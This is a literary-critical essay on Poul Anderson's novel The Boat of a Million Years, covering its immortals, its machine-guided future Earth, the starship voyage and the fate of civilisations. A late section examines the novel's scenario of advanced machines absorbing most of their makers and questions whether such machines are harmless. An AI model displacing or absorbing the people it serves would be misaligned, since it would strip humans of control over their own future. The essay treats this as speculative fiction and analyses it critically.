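# Poul Anderson's The Boat of a Million Years: human purpose in a future of capable machines

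## What is the novel about, and how does it reach the far future?

*The Boat of a Million Years* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Poul Anderson, published by Tor Books in November 1989. It follows eleven ageless people through history from 310 BC to 1975, and then into a future in which nobody ages and machines do almost all the work. Eight of them live to see that future, find no place for themselves in it, and leave by starship.

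Anderson (1926–2001) earned a physics degree at the University of Minnesota in 1948 and spent the next half century writing fiction. He produced about 85 novels and hundreds of stories, by the count in the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Anderson, Poul*. He knew Scandinavian languages and literature as well as he knew physics, and he wrote much fantasy and historical fiction in addition to science fiction. He won most of his prizes, including all seven of his Hugos, for stories and novellas. According to the SF Encyclopedia, none of his novels won a major science fiction award until *Genesis* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award in 2001.

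*The Boat of a Million Years* followed that pattern. SFWA, the American science fiction writers' association, gives the Nebula, and its page for the novel lists it among the nominees for best novel of 1989. Elizabeth Ann Scarborough's *The Healer's War* won. Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* won the Hugo in August 1990, and Fancyclopedia's *1990 Best Novel Hugo* lists Anderson's book among the four losing finalists. The novel was also a finalist for the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award, which went to Victor Koman's *Solomon's Knife*.

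The first edition of *The Boat of a Million Years* has 470 pages and nineteen chapters, most of which have their own date, country and leading character. One chapter, "The Comrade", had already appeared as a story in the magazine *Analog* in June 1988. A 1989 review in *Publishers Weekly* called the book "less a novel than a series of short stories and novelettes". That is a fair description of the first seventeen chapters, though a plot runs through them.

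### The rules of immortality

The immortals in the novel grow up normally and stop ageing at about twenty-five. After that, their lost teeth grow back, their wounds close without scars, their broken bones knit quickly, and infectious disease doesn't affect them, even in plague years. They also stay fertile for as long as they live. But they can still die. "We can be slain, drowned, burned, starved like any other men," Hanno, the central character, warns another immortal (quoted in Mal Warwick on Books). They cannot recover from a stab to the heart or a beheading. A scientist in the book asks whether tobacco could eventually give an immortal lung cancer, but doesn't have the data to answer.

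Three of the eleven die. Starkadh, a Viking who cares for plunder and fame, falls in battle. Nornagest, the oldest of them all, accepts baptism and then stops his own heart. Rufus, Hanno's companion for fifteen hundred years, is killed in 1872 defending a settler family in the American West. The eight who remain, called the Survivors in the final chapter, are therefore a selected group, who lived through caution as well as luck.

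Anderson's immortals are chance mutants who do not breed true. *Echoes Of Heinlein III* (2015), a post on Paul Shackley's blog about Anderson's work, compares them with Robert Heinlein's Howard Families, who breed for long life over generations but still eventually grow old. Tu Shan, from China, and Yukiko, from Japan, are both immortal, marry in the sixteenth century, and have only mortal children. That rules out the simplest kinds of inheritance. If one recessive gene caused agelessness, all their children would be immortal, because neither parent would have another version to pass on. If one dominant gene caused it, most or all of the children would be immortal. A rare combination of many genes, which each conception breaks up, fits better and would also explain why so few immortals appear in several thousand years.

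So an immortal cannot found a family that lasts, let alone a people. The children grow to look older than their parent, and the neighbours notice. Yukiko, in an earlier life as a Japanese court lady, tells a friend about the children she had to send away for adoption before the difference became too obvious: "That has hurt most. I wonder how much more I can endure."

Neighbours explain the immortals' agelessness differently from place to place. In Palmyra, in Syria, Aliyat's husband accuses her of witchcraft, and she flees for her life in 641. Four centuries later Svoboda, already a great-grandmother, has to leave her village near Kiev. In China, people treat Tu Shan more kindly. They take him for a Taoist sage, and the emperor's men invite him to court. He declines because he knows he has no wisdom to offer. Reverence is safer than facing a mob, but it also attracts the attention of governments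 and lasts only as long as the village stays remote.

The immortals usually move on every few decades under a new name. Patulcius, a Roman born in 27 BC, works as a minor official, first for Rome and later for the Byzantines and the Ottomans. He keeps the records that might reveal his age and writes letters of recommendation for his next identity. The immortals must also manage their memories, because endlessly accumulating experience could overwhelm them. Hanno has trained himself to store what he knows until he wants it, and claims to have "the art of controlling sorrow". Victoria Varga (1990), reviewing *The Boat of a Million Years* for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, argued that centuries of forced movement teach the brightest immortals to distrust every government and creed, and to look after themselves first. This habit matters again when they reach a society that wants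 to take care of them.

### From Massalia to Seattle

*The Boat of a Million Years* opens in 310 BC in Massalia, the Greek colony that became Marseille. Hanno, a Phoenician sailor, is more than six hundred years old, though the reader does not know it yet. He is applying for a job with Pytheas, a real Greek geographer who is planning a voyage to the far north. In this scene, available on Worlds Without End's page for the novel, Pytheas explains that merchants are paying for the expedition. The Gauls have made the land routes dangerous, and the merchants want to know what it would cost to bring amber, furs and slaves home by sea. Pytheas himself wants "to follow knowledge". Hanno says he wants to learn all he can about the earth and its peoples "while I am still above it", and cheerfully adds that he needs the work.

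Pytheas and his immortal guide get as far as Norway. On the way they stop at Stonehenge, where Pytheas stands at the centre of the ring and works out that the sun must rise over one outer stone on Midsummer's Day. He cannot stay to check, and complains to his guide, "Our lives are a million years too short." Their pairing sets up much of what follows. Pytheas is a mortal who wants knowledge badly enough to sail into unknown waters for it, and his guide shares that wish but can pursue it indefinitely.

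Hanno spends most of the next two thousand years looking for other immortals and finds few. He finds Rufus in Bordeaux in 359. In the eleventh century he spends a night with Svoboda in Kiev, but neither suspects that the other is immortal. A little later, in Constantinople, he recognises that Aliyat, by then an expensive courtesan, is immortal. She doesn't want anyone to disturb the life she has built, so she betrays him, and he barely escapes.

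In 1640 Hanno asks Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of France, whether people like him could at last live openly. A century earlier, Hanno had left a sealed box in a church, with a description of himself inside and instructions not to open it for a hundred years. Richelieu tells him to go back into hiding, because the news would add to Europe's turmoil and rulers would treat the immortals badly. He could imprison Hanno or have him killed, but he does neither. Hanno takes the advice, and the immortals keep their secret for more than three hundred years.

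By 1975, the date of the long eighteenth chapter, Hanno is rich, lives mainly in Seattle, and has many identities. *Section 3 Revisited* (Shackley, 2015) lists an elderly millionaire called Tomek, Tomek's lawyer, the editor of a political magazine, the founder of a research institute, and about a dozen more in four countries, some of which exist only as papers to be used in an escape. The Rufus Memorial Institute, named after Hanno's dead friend, studies why living things age, and its interest in long-lived families gives him a respectable reason to look for more immortals.

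Hanno's search finally succeeds. Wanderer, a Native American whom Hanno had tracked down in 1872, fetches Tu Shan and Yukiko from a Himalayan village. Hanno meets Svoboda again in a hotel room, and this time they realise who they are. In New York, Aliyat has already joined Corinne Macandal, who escaped from slavery in the 1850s and now leads a religious and charitable movement. The two women see an advertisement for "Longevity Studies" and have to decide whether it is a trap. Hanno had located Patulcius, still a contented clerk, in Turkey in 1938. The group now numbers eight, conveniently four men and four women, as Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Boat of a Million Years* observes.

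The institute's director, Samuel Giannotti, knows what Hanno is and wants him to say so publicly. He argues that ending old age would then become everybody's first priority, and that the answer might come quite soon, because knowing a human body can do it is a large part of solving the problem. In the meantime, he says, people who expected to live for centuries would have much less appetite for war and terrorism. Hanno replies that the result would be chaos, and that if anyone exposed him he would destroy the evidence and disappear. Richelieu made the same argument earlier in the novel, and Shackley thinks Hanno is right.

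The choice between secrecy and publicity is closer than Hanno allows. Giannotti's hopes for world peace are speculative, but his second step is strong, because a living example would show scientists that the problem has a solution, which is often the hardest thing to be sure of. If publicity brought the treatment forward by even one year, it would save everyone who would otherwise have died of old age in that year, and those lives have to be weighed against the disorder Hanno fears. Hanno does not make this comparison because he has survived for three thousand years by staying quiet, and his mind is made up before Giannotti raises the question.

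In 1975 the danger comes from Edmund Moriarty, a liberal senator whom Hanno's magazine attacks. He has investigators follow its editor, and they find odd facts about five of the eight. Shackley's *Pocatello, Kringler, Svoboda And Tannahill* (2015) explains that this comes to little because Moriarty does not know what he has found, and Hanno only has to outlive him. The group fakes some deaths, takes new names and scatters. Sean M. Brooks, a regular commenter on the blog, was not convinced. He wrote under *Echoes Of Heinlein III* that a senator with the FBI behind him could see through a false death, and that the files would still be there for the next investigator. Elisabeth Carey, reviewing *The Boat of a Million Years* for the New England Science Fiction Association, makes much the same complaint about the decades that follow. Brooks and Carey have the stronger argument. Outliving an enemy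 works much less well against an archive than it did when there were only rumours and parish registers, and Hanno should know this, since he runs an institute that looks for long-lived families.

The next chapter jumps ahead by a long but unstated time to Hanno in orbit around Jupiter, steering a robot craft down into the atmosphere. Ageing has become optional for all humans, and the immortals have told the world about themselves. Anderson gives no chapter to the discovery or the years of adjustment, so the book never shows whether Hanno's prediction of chaos was right. Readers differ on who deserves the credit for the discovery. Thomcat (2017), in a reader review, has the eight working together to give everyone immortality. Carey writes only that ageing "becomes a solved problem for everyone", and Kirkus that immortality for all "becomes possible". Either way, immortality no longer sets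 the Survivors apart, though only they remember the world before.

### The title, and the two chapters called "Thule"

Anderson took the title from lines he prints at the front of the book, from a version of the Egyptian *Book of Going Forth by Daylight*, usually called the Book of the Dead, that dates from about the Eighteenth Dynasty (roughly 1550 to 1290 BC). The lines are a prayer that a dead man may set out in the sunrise boat, reach port in the sunset boat, travel among the stars, and "journey in a Boat of a Million Years". M. A. Murray tells the myth behind it in *Ancient Egyptian Legends* (1920). The sun god Ra sails along a river in the sky and then through the Duat, the world of night. His vessel is called the Boat of Millions of Years, but it has one name at dawn and another in the evening. The two boats in the prayer are therefore the same boat at different hours, and the dead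 man asks to travel on it. Anderson's characters get the endless voyage without dying first, and in the last chapter they also travel among the stars. The title also recalls Pytheas's wish for a million years, which he didn't get because he had to go home.

The first and last chapters are both titled "Thule". The word comes from the historical Pytheas, who used it for a land he said he had reached in the far north. His own book is lost. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Norwegian Island Claims to Be Fabled Land Thule* recounts that later writers such as Strabo and Pliny had only scraps of it and had to guess where Thule was, and that the Roman poet Virgil called the place *ultima*, "most extreme". Thule came to stand for the last place anyone could reach. Hanno's first words in the novel are "To sail beyond the world", and when Pytheas objects that he cannot mean it, Hanno laughs and says it is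 a figure of speech. In the final chapter he does it, aboard a starship that the Survivors have named *Pytheas*. By repeating the title, Anderson presents the two voyages as the same kind of act, which Hanno undertakes both times out of curiosity.

### How the last chapter is laid out

The second "Thule", chapter XIX, is the longest in the book. Its 34 numbered sub-chapters fill pages 455 to 600 of the London edition of 1991, a little under a quarter of the novel. The first eight show how each of the Survivors is managing in the new age, beginning with Hanno alone in his spacecraft and moving on to Tu Shan, who is trying to live by farming and handicrafts. Hanno then asks the people and machines in charge, in a debate, for a ship with a human crew. *Pytheas* leaves the Solar System in the twelfth sub-chapter, on page 499, so only about 45 pages are about the Earth of the future. The remaining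 hundred cover the voyage, a quarrel over its course that nearly breaks up the group, and meetings with the Alloi, a long-lived species of star travellers, and with other non-human life. The Survivors eventually make a home "four and a third light-centuries from Earth".

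## What is life like on the future Earth, and why do the Survivors not fit in?

Anderson sets the last chapter at an unstated date, long after people have stopped growing old. On this future Earth, machines make all the goods and perform most of the services, which people use as freely as air. Everyone also receives an equal allotment called a basic share, which works rather like money. People use it to claim things that machines cannot multiply, such as land, and to help coordinate what they do. As Paul Shackley remarks on his blog, Poul Anderson Appreciation (2016), Anderson often gives an important fact only once, in dialogue, so readers can easily miss how the economy works.

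The planet needs constant upkeep. In *Future Thule II* (2015), another post on the blog, Shackley lists weather control, maintenance of the atmosphere, and many billions of artificial micro-organisms that clean the environment. Whales died out, but re-created ones now live in the sea, which also has fish farms and towns built on barges. At night people can see the lights of cities on the Moon but not many stars, because the machinery that controls the weather and transmits energy makes the air glow.

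People can remake themselves almost as easily as they remake the planet. Raphael, a man Aliyat has had a relationship with, is now a woman called Fiera. Her organs, glands, muscles and bones have all regrown, a much deeper change than surgery and hormones could make. She hopes to have a non-human body next. People can also alter their personalities, because brains are as easy to change as bodies.

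Anyone can put questions to an artificial intelligence that serves the whole planet. It claims to understand physics completely, to have worked out every possible biochemistry, and to know the limits of technology.

Shackley asks why such a society would need anything like money. People now earn wages by producing goods and spend them on other goods, and money is a convenient standard for the exchange. When goods are free and nobody has to earn a living, he sees no reason for the basic share to take that form. His objection works for goods like bread, but land is still scarce. If a thousand people want to live on the same small bay, machines can build a thousand houses but cannot make the bay any longer. Somebody has to run a lottery, judge who deserves a place, or let people bid. If everyone bids from an equal budget, those who care most about the bay can have it by giving up something else.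 An equal allotment of something like money is therefore a sensible way to distribute land. Shackley does approve of the equality, which gives everyone the same stake in society and its technology.

### How the eight are managing

Tu Shan, who is more than two thousand years old and used to village life, tries to go on living by farming and handicrafts. He can still grow food and make useful objects, but nobody will go hungry or do without if he stops.

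Patulcius has lost a career that lasted about as long. After the Ottomans he worked for the Turkish Republic, and then for rulers called the Dynasts. Once the immortals had gone public, he helped the advanced civilisation absorb societies that had fallen behind it. That was real administrative work, but it ended when the job was complete. Now the curator of Oxford tells him that she has nothing for him to do, because communities have dissolved and people have become "purely individuals", loyal only to small groupings that keep changing. He therefore has no organisation to manage and no parties with lasting interests to mediate between.

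Aliyat lives in a single room whose walls can form any piece of equipment and show any scene. She often has them recreate medieval Constantinople, with its sounds and smells. The likeness is good because she was one of the designers' main consultants. She once betrayed Hanno to protect the life she had built in the real city, but nothing in the copy could matter to her in that way, because she can switch it off. Fiera visits her in the room as a solid-looking image. Shackley writes that this society is liberating for many people and overwhelming for Aliyat.

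Wanderer visits a reservation for people who have chosen to remain mortal. Their numbers are falling because their children, once grown, opt for immortality and reversible sterilisation. As Carey recounts, Wanderer had already lived through the arrival of the horse among his people and then the American conquest of the tribes. Soldiers and settlers destroyed his people's way of life, but the mortals' way of life is disappearing without an enemy. It would be hard to preserve it without taking the choice away from their children.

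Yukiko has permission to live alone on an atoll, although the Earth is short of room. She has chosen seclusion before, when she left court life in medieval Japan and became a Buddhist nun. Solitude like this used to give people time to think about the nature of the world, and Yukiko has more time than any hermit in history. But she can ask the planetary intelligence about physics or biochemistry and get a finished answer, so it's hard to see what her own study could add.

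Hanno and Svoboda look for places where something can still go wrong. Hanno explores the Solar System alone for two years or more, on what the novel calls a "Trial run", but he leaves the descent into Jupiter's atmosphere to a robot. Svoboda, who fought as a soldier in the Second World War, climbs mountains on the Moon. Her party is crossing a ledge in single file when the rock gives way under the leader. She sees small pits near the break and works out that a shower of meteoroids once hit the spot, and that radiation probably weakened the stone further. Nobody needed to cross the ledge, but the danger was real once they were on it, and her correct reading of the rock was useful to everyone behind her.

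The eighth sub-chapter focuses on Corinne Macandal and on human minds that interact and merge with artificial intelligence. Her old charity work in New York has no counterpart here, because everything is free and nobody needs charity in the usual sense. Merging is the most drastic answer to the problem all eight Survivors face. A person who joined with a machine might no longer feel useless beside it, but it isn't clear how much of the person would remain. This question comes up again when the Survivors learn what has happened to other civilisations.

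### Work, community and discovery

Anderson uses these portraits to argue that people act because somebody needs them to, or because they want to find something out. On the future Earth everyone is comfortable and science is finished, so neither reason remains. People are left to change their bodies, furnish their surroundings and wait. Greg Costikyan, in Reason's *Immortal Questions*, reads the chapter as a question about what people become when they no longer have to strive, and Varga likewise asks how the human animal manages without problems to struggle against.

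The argument conflates several losses that have different causes and would need different remedies. Tu Shan wants to be useful, Patulcius needs a community as much as he needs a job, and Hanno wants to see what nobody has seen. More customers would help Tu Shan but not Hanno. A person can also lose one of these things and keep the others. A retired person with a large family has lost work but not community, and an astronomer working alone may have plenty to discover but hardly anyone to talk to.

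Some work remains. The designers of the imitation Constantinople needed Aliyat because she remembered the city, and Oxford still has a curator. Shackley calls the free services "machinable", which leaves room for others in which it matters that a person does them. Tu Shan might find collectors who want a bowl because he made it, but he is used to neighbours who need something to eat from. Demand for such work is also likely to be small and to run out. The designers won't need Aliyat once she has described every street she remembers. A better remedy for the loss of work would be to put people somewhere that machines have not already made comfortable, where they depend on a farmer's skill to eat.

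The loss of community is harder to explain by machines alone, and it is Shackley's main point of disagreement with Anderson. Shackley doubts that people could become pure individuals, because he thinks social interaction is fundamental to being human. He also expects that bringing the full benefits of technology to everyone on Earth will take collective action on a huge scale, and that this effort will create a new kind of society in which people develop by working with many others. He wants Anderson to show people acting together, but the chapter mostly shows them one at a time.

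Some of this misses the curator's point, which is that people no longer belong to the kind of group that lasts for decades, with common interests and disputes to settle. They still have company. Fiera visits Aliyat, and the climbers on the Moon trust one another with their lives. Losing such groups is a smaller and more believable loss than the end of social life. The novel also includes the collective effort that Shackley expects. Patulcius took part in it, but it has ended, as a movement to bring technology to everyone can when it succeeds.

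Shackley's argument is stronger if he means that people also form groups for reasons other than need. Families, congregations and choirs survive among people who could easily feed themselves without them. Anderson seems to assume that lasting groups fall apart once their members stop depending on one another. The shrinking reservation is his best evidence, since its people have a shared purpose and still can't keep their children from leaving. But members of the reservation must accept death, which few groups require, so its failure is weak evidence about groups like choirs. If the trouble is a lack of lasting groups, the remedy is to give people a common project and a reason to stay with it, which wouldn't require anyone to be poor.

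The argument about discovery is the weakest of the three as it stands. People can know the laws of physics and every possible biochemistry without knowing what exists, which of those biochemistries occur, where they occur, or what the creatures made of them are like. Anderson includes counterexamples in the novel. Robots have found that life is rare, but they have also found six species that might be intelligent. Three use stone tools, and the other three behave in ways that could be elaborate instinct or could express very different kinds of mind. An orbiting array of instruments called the Web has also picked up signals from twenty-three astronomically unusual sources. The signals seem to carry information, but nobody can read them.

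Much remains to be discovered, but a person on Earth can do little to help. Robots are travelling to the nearest of the strange sources at close to the speed of light. They will arrive in about a thousand years, and their reports might take another fifteen hundred to come back. Hanno has already lived longer than those twenty-five centuries, so he can reasonably plan around the delay, but until the reports arrive he can only wait. His loss has less to do with the planetary intelligence and its finished physics than with the distance to the stars and the use of machines to explore them in people's place, so the obvious remedy is to let him go himself.

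Anderson's other books suggest that he was unsure whether a complete theory would end curiosity. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017) compares two of them. In the *Harvest of Stars* series, the artificial intelligences of the Solar System find that everything new fits their Theory of Everything, so they lose interest in the outside universe and turn inward. In *Genesis*, machine intelligences spread among the stars develop new kinds of mathematics, make art, and create life to see how it develops. They know at least as much science as the others but stay curious. *Genesis* is more convincing on this point, because people who understand how something is possible often still want to see it.

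Another problem with the case is that all eight Survivors learned to live when food was short and strangers were dangerous. Their unhappiness might show only that they are old. Fiera seems to be having a good time, and the grown children of the mortals choose the new life even though they know another. Anderson could reply that the Survivors are probably the most adaptable people who have ever lived, since between them they have coped with slavery, conquest and the fall of several empires. Patulcius found an office job under every government for two thousand years, so if he cannot find one now, the change must be larger than usual. But every one of those governments needed clerks. He was always adapting to societies with more work than people to do it, and nothing in his past prepared him for the opposite. The portraits are therefore good evidence that people formed by scarcity would suffer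 in this society, but much weaker evidence about people born into it.

### Do machines run the place, and has it stopped moving?

Carey calls this world "AI-controlled" and places it in the same future as *The Stars Are Also Fire*, one of the *Harvest of Stars* books. Shackley lists the two as separate futures, and the way the machines treat people in each supports him. In the *Harvest* books the machines regard unpredictable human activity as a threat to their order, while in *The Boat of a Million Years* they seem untroubled by it. When Hanno asks for a starship, he has to persuade seven specialists, who are human, electronic or both and include an Engineer, a Psychologist, an Economist and an Artist. Humans therefore share in the decisions, although their minds can merge with others, so it may not always be possible to tell which part of a decision was theirs.

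No one forces people to live in the approved way. The mortals may grow old if they like, and Yukiko has her atoll. But Yukiko needed permission to live alone, and Hanno cannot build a ship without it. The grown children who become immortal also accept sterilisation, presumably because a crowded planet where nobody dies of age has little room for births. They choose it and it is reversible, but a person who wants both a long life and several children may have to ask permission. "Controlled" is too strong a word for this society, but "machine-guided" is fair if it means that people depend on machines for nearly everything and take advice they cannot check.

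"Stagnant" is also only partly right. People still invent, growing new skeletons and bringing back whales, and their robots are on their way to sources hundreds of parsecs away (a parsec is a little over three light-years). But the wish to go anywhere in person has faded. Konkin (1990), in *Poul Anderson, our new ‘Old Man’*, describes the rest of mankind as giving up outward life for an inward one. That is too sweeping for a civilisation with cities on the Moon, but it fits the fact that no one is interested in making Mars and Venus habitable, although engineers could. Shackley considers this psychological change as massive as the technological one.

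It is odd that people lost interest in making two more planets habitable, because Earth is crowded and land is one of the few things they still have to ration. The likeliest explanation is that anyone in a room like Aliyat's can have a wide view on the wall within a day, whereas remaking Mars would take a very long time and a great deal of cooperation among people who have become pure individuals. Machines could do the labour, but people would still have to want the result together, and for long enough to see it through.

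## Why do they leave, and what do they learn about machines?

The Survivors leave because Hanno asks for a starship and gets one. He was a sailor long before he was a businessman, and Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015) quotes the 1975 chapter, where he is stuck with office life and "wanted a deck again under his feet". In the future he has a one-man spacecraft, but he can't leave the Solar System in it. A starship would take him further and give the other seven Survivors jobs that somebody depended on.

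### The debate over a crew

The specialists who hear Hanno's request are an Engineer, a Psychologist, an Economist, an Astronomer, an Artist, a Sociologist and an Administrator. Robots are already on their way, which is the obvious objection to sending people. A robot needs no food or air and wouldn't suffer on a journey of a thousand years. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Donald Goldsmith argue for robots over human crews in *The End of Astronauts: Why Robots Are the Future of Exploration* (2022). Centauri Dreams' *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023) discusses their case beside the example of Captain Cook, whose ship *Endeavour* could stay away for years because, unlike a starship, it could call at ports for supplies.

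Hanno once used this argument himself. In the opening chapter, which Worlds Without End excerpts, Pytheas wants an escort of warships, and Hanno talks him out of it by asking, "how do you carry food and water for all those rowers?" He recommends sail, which does the rowers' work without needing food or water. The same reasoning favors robot probes, which have no crew to supply.

During the debate Hanno also thinks, "If only life and awareness weren't so seldom, so incidental or accidental." Their rarity supports both the case for sending robots and the case for sending people. Most voyages will find dead rock, which a robot can survey well, but meeting another intelligence would be so unusual that people might reasonably want to be there. Poul Anderson Appreciation contrasts this rarity with Anderson's Technic History, a series in which intelligent species are so common that a traveller can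 hardly avoid them.

The best reason for a crew is that these eight people want to go. In Massalia, Hanno told Pytheas that knowledge "has a trick of paying off in unexpected ways". That was a good reason to send a ship when only people could bring the knowledge back, but it doesn't justify a crew once robots can. A crew could also make decisions on the spot without waiting centuries for instructions from home, but so could a sufficiently intelligent robot.

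The specialists agree to the ship, and their decision is easy to defend. One ship takes few resources for a civilisation that gives away almost everything it makes, and all eight passengers are volunteers. The case for robots counts against making crewed flight the normal way to explore, and Hanno isn't asking for that.

### The voyage of *Pytheas*

Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Pytheas* (2025) describes the departure in detail. The ship swings around Jupiter to leave the plane of the planets' orbits, and the Survivors mark the turn with a drum, a dance and a song that "called to the spirits". Robots then go outside to set up a scoop and a fire chamber. An ordinary rocket drive pushes the ship until it is moving fast enough to gather the thin hydrogen of space in its force fields. Lasers strip the electrons from the atoms, and the fields steer the charged gas safely past the hull into the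 chamber. There a little antimatter annihilates some of the gas, and the energy sets off nuclear fusion in the rest. The fusion powers the fields, which expel the gas behind the ship and drive it forward.

Because *Pytheas* collects hydrogen along the way, it can keep accelerating hard enough to give the crew their normal weight. Anderson has it cover half a light-year in less than a year and approach the speed of light, and his figures are about right. At that acceleration, the first half light-year takes about eleven months by the ship's clocks, by which point the ship is moving at three quarters of light speed. He is less careful when he describes the Sun, seen from near Jupiter, as "scarcely more than the brightest among the stars". Jim Baerg, commenting on the blog, points out that it would still be a twenty-fifth as bright as it is from Earth, which is plenty of light to walk by.

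Less time passes on a ship travelling close to the speed of light than at home. If *Pytheas* flew straight to a star about 433 light-years away, accelerating for half the distance and braking for the other half, the crew would live through about twelve years while 435 passed on Earth. Shackley recalls, in a post on Poul Anderson Appreciation, that a British astronomer once told him a return journey would cancel the time difference built up on the way out. The astronomer was wrong, because the effect depends on speed, not direction. If the Survivors turned round at once and came home, they would find Earth about 870 years older than when they left.

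Early in the voyage, Tu Shan says that it is natural to die and asks, now that people have stopped dying of old age, "Will it in the end cost the race its soul?" Shackley hears an echo of the Gospel question about what it profits a man to gain the whole world and lose his own soul. Tu Shan's own life is evidence against the simple form of this fear, because he was content for nearly all of two thousand years, while he had neighbours who needed him. If people on Earth have lost something, changes to their work and communities are a more likely cause than the end of death from old age. But Tu Shan lived among mortals, and his children grew old and his village changed around him. His question is still a fair one, because nobody has yet lived for long in a world where no one dies and makes way for others.

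Hanno wants to find out who else is travelling among the stars, so he changes the ship's course against the crew's wishes, and they are furious. In three thousand years he has learned to resent rulers who decide what happens to other people, yet he does the same to seven companions who cannot leave the ship. He had already done something similar in 1975, when he kept immortality from the whole human race. The discoveries that follow are valuable, but they don't justify his decision, because he could not have known about them when he made it and the others had as much at stake as he did.

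### The Alloi and the Ithagene

The new course brings the Survivors to a star they name Tritos, where they find two intelligent species. The Alloi are also visitors. In Anderson's description, as collected by Shackley, an Allos has two arms and two legs, but a green stalk in place of a trunk, fingers that branch until the smallest are as fine as hairs, and a pair of wings that control its temperature and sense light. It has nothing that corresponds to a single brain. The Ithagene are natives of the second planet, Xenogaia. They have three sexes and barrel-shaped bodies with four legs, no head, and a covering of large scales. The Survivors assume that bare pink skin would disgust the Ithagene, so they never undress in front of them.

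Neither species is hostile. Hanno and Yukiko spend a long time aboard the Alloi's mother ship, studying and exploring, while the other six build a settlement called Hestia on Xenogaia. They farm, start families, and trade goods and ideas with the Ithagene. The arrangement keeps Hanno away from most of the people he overruled and returns Tu Shan to a life in which it matters whether the crops grow. Hanno later nearly dies in a storm at sea on the planet, and reflects that the universe holds as many surprises as stars and that "someday one of them was bound to kill you". On the future Earth, he would have had to go looking for such danger.

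The Alloi live for at least thirty thousand years. They left their last star fifteen thousand years ago, and they know of voyages by various species going back a million and a half years. Nobody in the Solar System noticed them because the travellers are few and their engines give off radiation only at the beginning and end of a trip. The travellers coast in between, which saves antimatter and allows a bigger ship. Explorers of different species leave reports at stations orbiting certain stars, and the stations relay these to one another. The nearest station to Tritos is 147 light-years away.

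### What usually happens to a civilisation

In sub-chapter 33 Anderson describes what normally happens to people who learn to build starships. Slower-than-light travel is expensive and unpleasant for living beings, so they soon send robots. The robots report back until the delay grows too long or the data too plentiful for anyone at home to handle. Searching beyond "a light-century or two" isn't worth the trouble. The robots carry on, meeting the robots of other civilisations at black holes, the centre of the galaxy and other interesting places. Meanwhile, the machines at home become superior to their makers and absorb most of them.

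Corinne Macandal's part of the chapter hinted at this absorption when she considered human minds that merge with artificial ones. On Earth it was one option among many, but elsewhere most people seem to end up taking it. Where the original species survives, its members have usually turned inward to look for joys or "possibly imaginary enlightenments" that no machine can help them find. A few living crews are still exploring, including the Alloi and now the Survivors.

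A radio question to the station 147 light-years away can't be answered in less than 294 years. A mortal who asked would be dead for two centuries or more before the reply came. For an Allos, the wait is under one per cent of a lifetime, the same share as about nine months for someone who lives to eighty.

The delay is therefore a much better reason for mortals to give up than for people who don't age, and by this stage nobody on Earth has to age. People have time to wait for the answer, but they seem to have lost the lasting interest in the question that they would need. Anderson presents their giving up as a result of distance, when it is partly a result of their temperament.

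The other half of the reason for the limit is the flood of data, since the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Roughly fifteen thousand lie within a hundred light-years of the Sun, and doubling the radius multiplies the total by eight. People could not read reports on a hundred thousand planetary systems, but a machine that has worked out every possible biochemistry ought to manage. Earth does not keep to the limit either. Its robots are on their way to sources a thousand light-years away, at least five times the limit. The radius makes sense as the distance at which routine surveys stop, with exceptions for anything strange enough, but not as a barrier.

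Anderson also uses the limit to explain why the galaxy isn't full of von Neumann probes. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) defines one as a hypothetical machine that can copy itself. If a probe copied itself at every star, its owners would pay for only the first. In the novel nobody builds them, because everyone foresees that the reports would be useless. Shackley admires this as a neat example of a science fiction writer explaining why the world looks the way it does. In Anderson's novel *Starfarers*, people do build such machines, but the copies mutate and never finish the job.

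Mutation explains the empty galaxy better than restraint does. If restraint alone keeps the galaxy empty, every civilisation must show it. A single species that wanted its machines everywhere, out of religion or vanity or simply because it could, would be enough to fill the galaxy. Copies that spread at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in about a million years, and the Alloi know of explorers who set out longer ago than that.

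Shackley disagrees with Anderson about the people at home. He sees no reason why they must either join the machines or retreat into themselves, when some could stay in the Solar System and study the universe from there, as astronomers do now. The plot supports him, because the Alloi have put a transmitter in orbit around Tritos, and Earth's array of instruments, the Web, could pick up its signals. Somebody on Earth might then read the reports of a million and a half years of exploration. Anderson might answer that the machines would read them first and understand them better, but that would be no reason for a curious person to stop, just as chess players did not give up the game when computers began to beat them.

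### Are the machines harmless?

A speaker in sub-chapter 33 is confident that "the advanced, independent robots are no threat to us". These postbiotics, as Anderson calls them, spend their time on mathematics and beauty, and living beings are free to explore and settle planets. Shackley finds this quite believable, and thinks the war between machines and people in some of Anderson's later books may be less plausible.

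The novel offers little evidence for this claim, because the Survivors have yet to deal with an independent machine intelligence in its own territory. No machine has wiped out the travelling species in its long career, which is some evidence. But a crew that had met a dangerous machine would not have come back to report it. The travellers are also few and own little, so their safety shows only that machines ignore beings who don't get in their way. Machines might treat a thriving colony with its own industry differently.

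The claim is also hard to reconcile with the usual fate of civilisations, which is for machines to absorb most of their makers. That is a larger effect than most conquerors have on the people they conquer. If everyone joined gladly and kept something of themselves, this may do no harm. But people can drift into a merger because every alternative has become lonely or pointless, as several have for the Survivors, and a machine that only wanted to do mathematics could bring this about without ill will.

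Anderson tried other answers before and after *The Boat of a Million Years*. The robot in his story "Quixote and the Windmill" has the same problem as the Survivors. It is the first machine able to do any kind of work, but there is no work for it, so, as Shackley observes, nobody needs to build a second. *Poul Anderson Appreciation* (2017) notes that in the later *Harvest of Stars* books, where the machines do see people as a threat, humanity declines in the Solar System but flourishes around other stars. On his website, the novelist John C. Wright describes the Earth of *Harvest of Stars* as drawn into an "over-comfortable" life with no room for pioneers. In *Genesis*, people die out on Earth, a machine intelligence re-creates them, and other machines dispute its right to do so. The machines also hope to rebuild the universe so that minds can outlast the stars. Their interests are as lofty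 as those of the postbiotics, but nobody could expect to avoid a project that large.

### Hanno and the outcasts

The beings who still travel are, in the novel's words, "left-overs, malcontents, atavisms, outcasts". Hanno takes comfort in this because he thinks such creatures began every new stage of evolution. Fish doing badly in the water crawled onto land. Amphibians crowded the ancestors of the reptiles out of the swamps, birds took to the air under pressure, and mammals lived wherever the dinosaurs left room. Some apes lost their place in the trees. His own Phoenicians went to sea because they held only a thin strip of coast, and people uncomfortable in Europe sailed to America and Australia. Now the Survivors, who don't fit on Earth, have gone to the stars.

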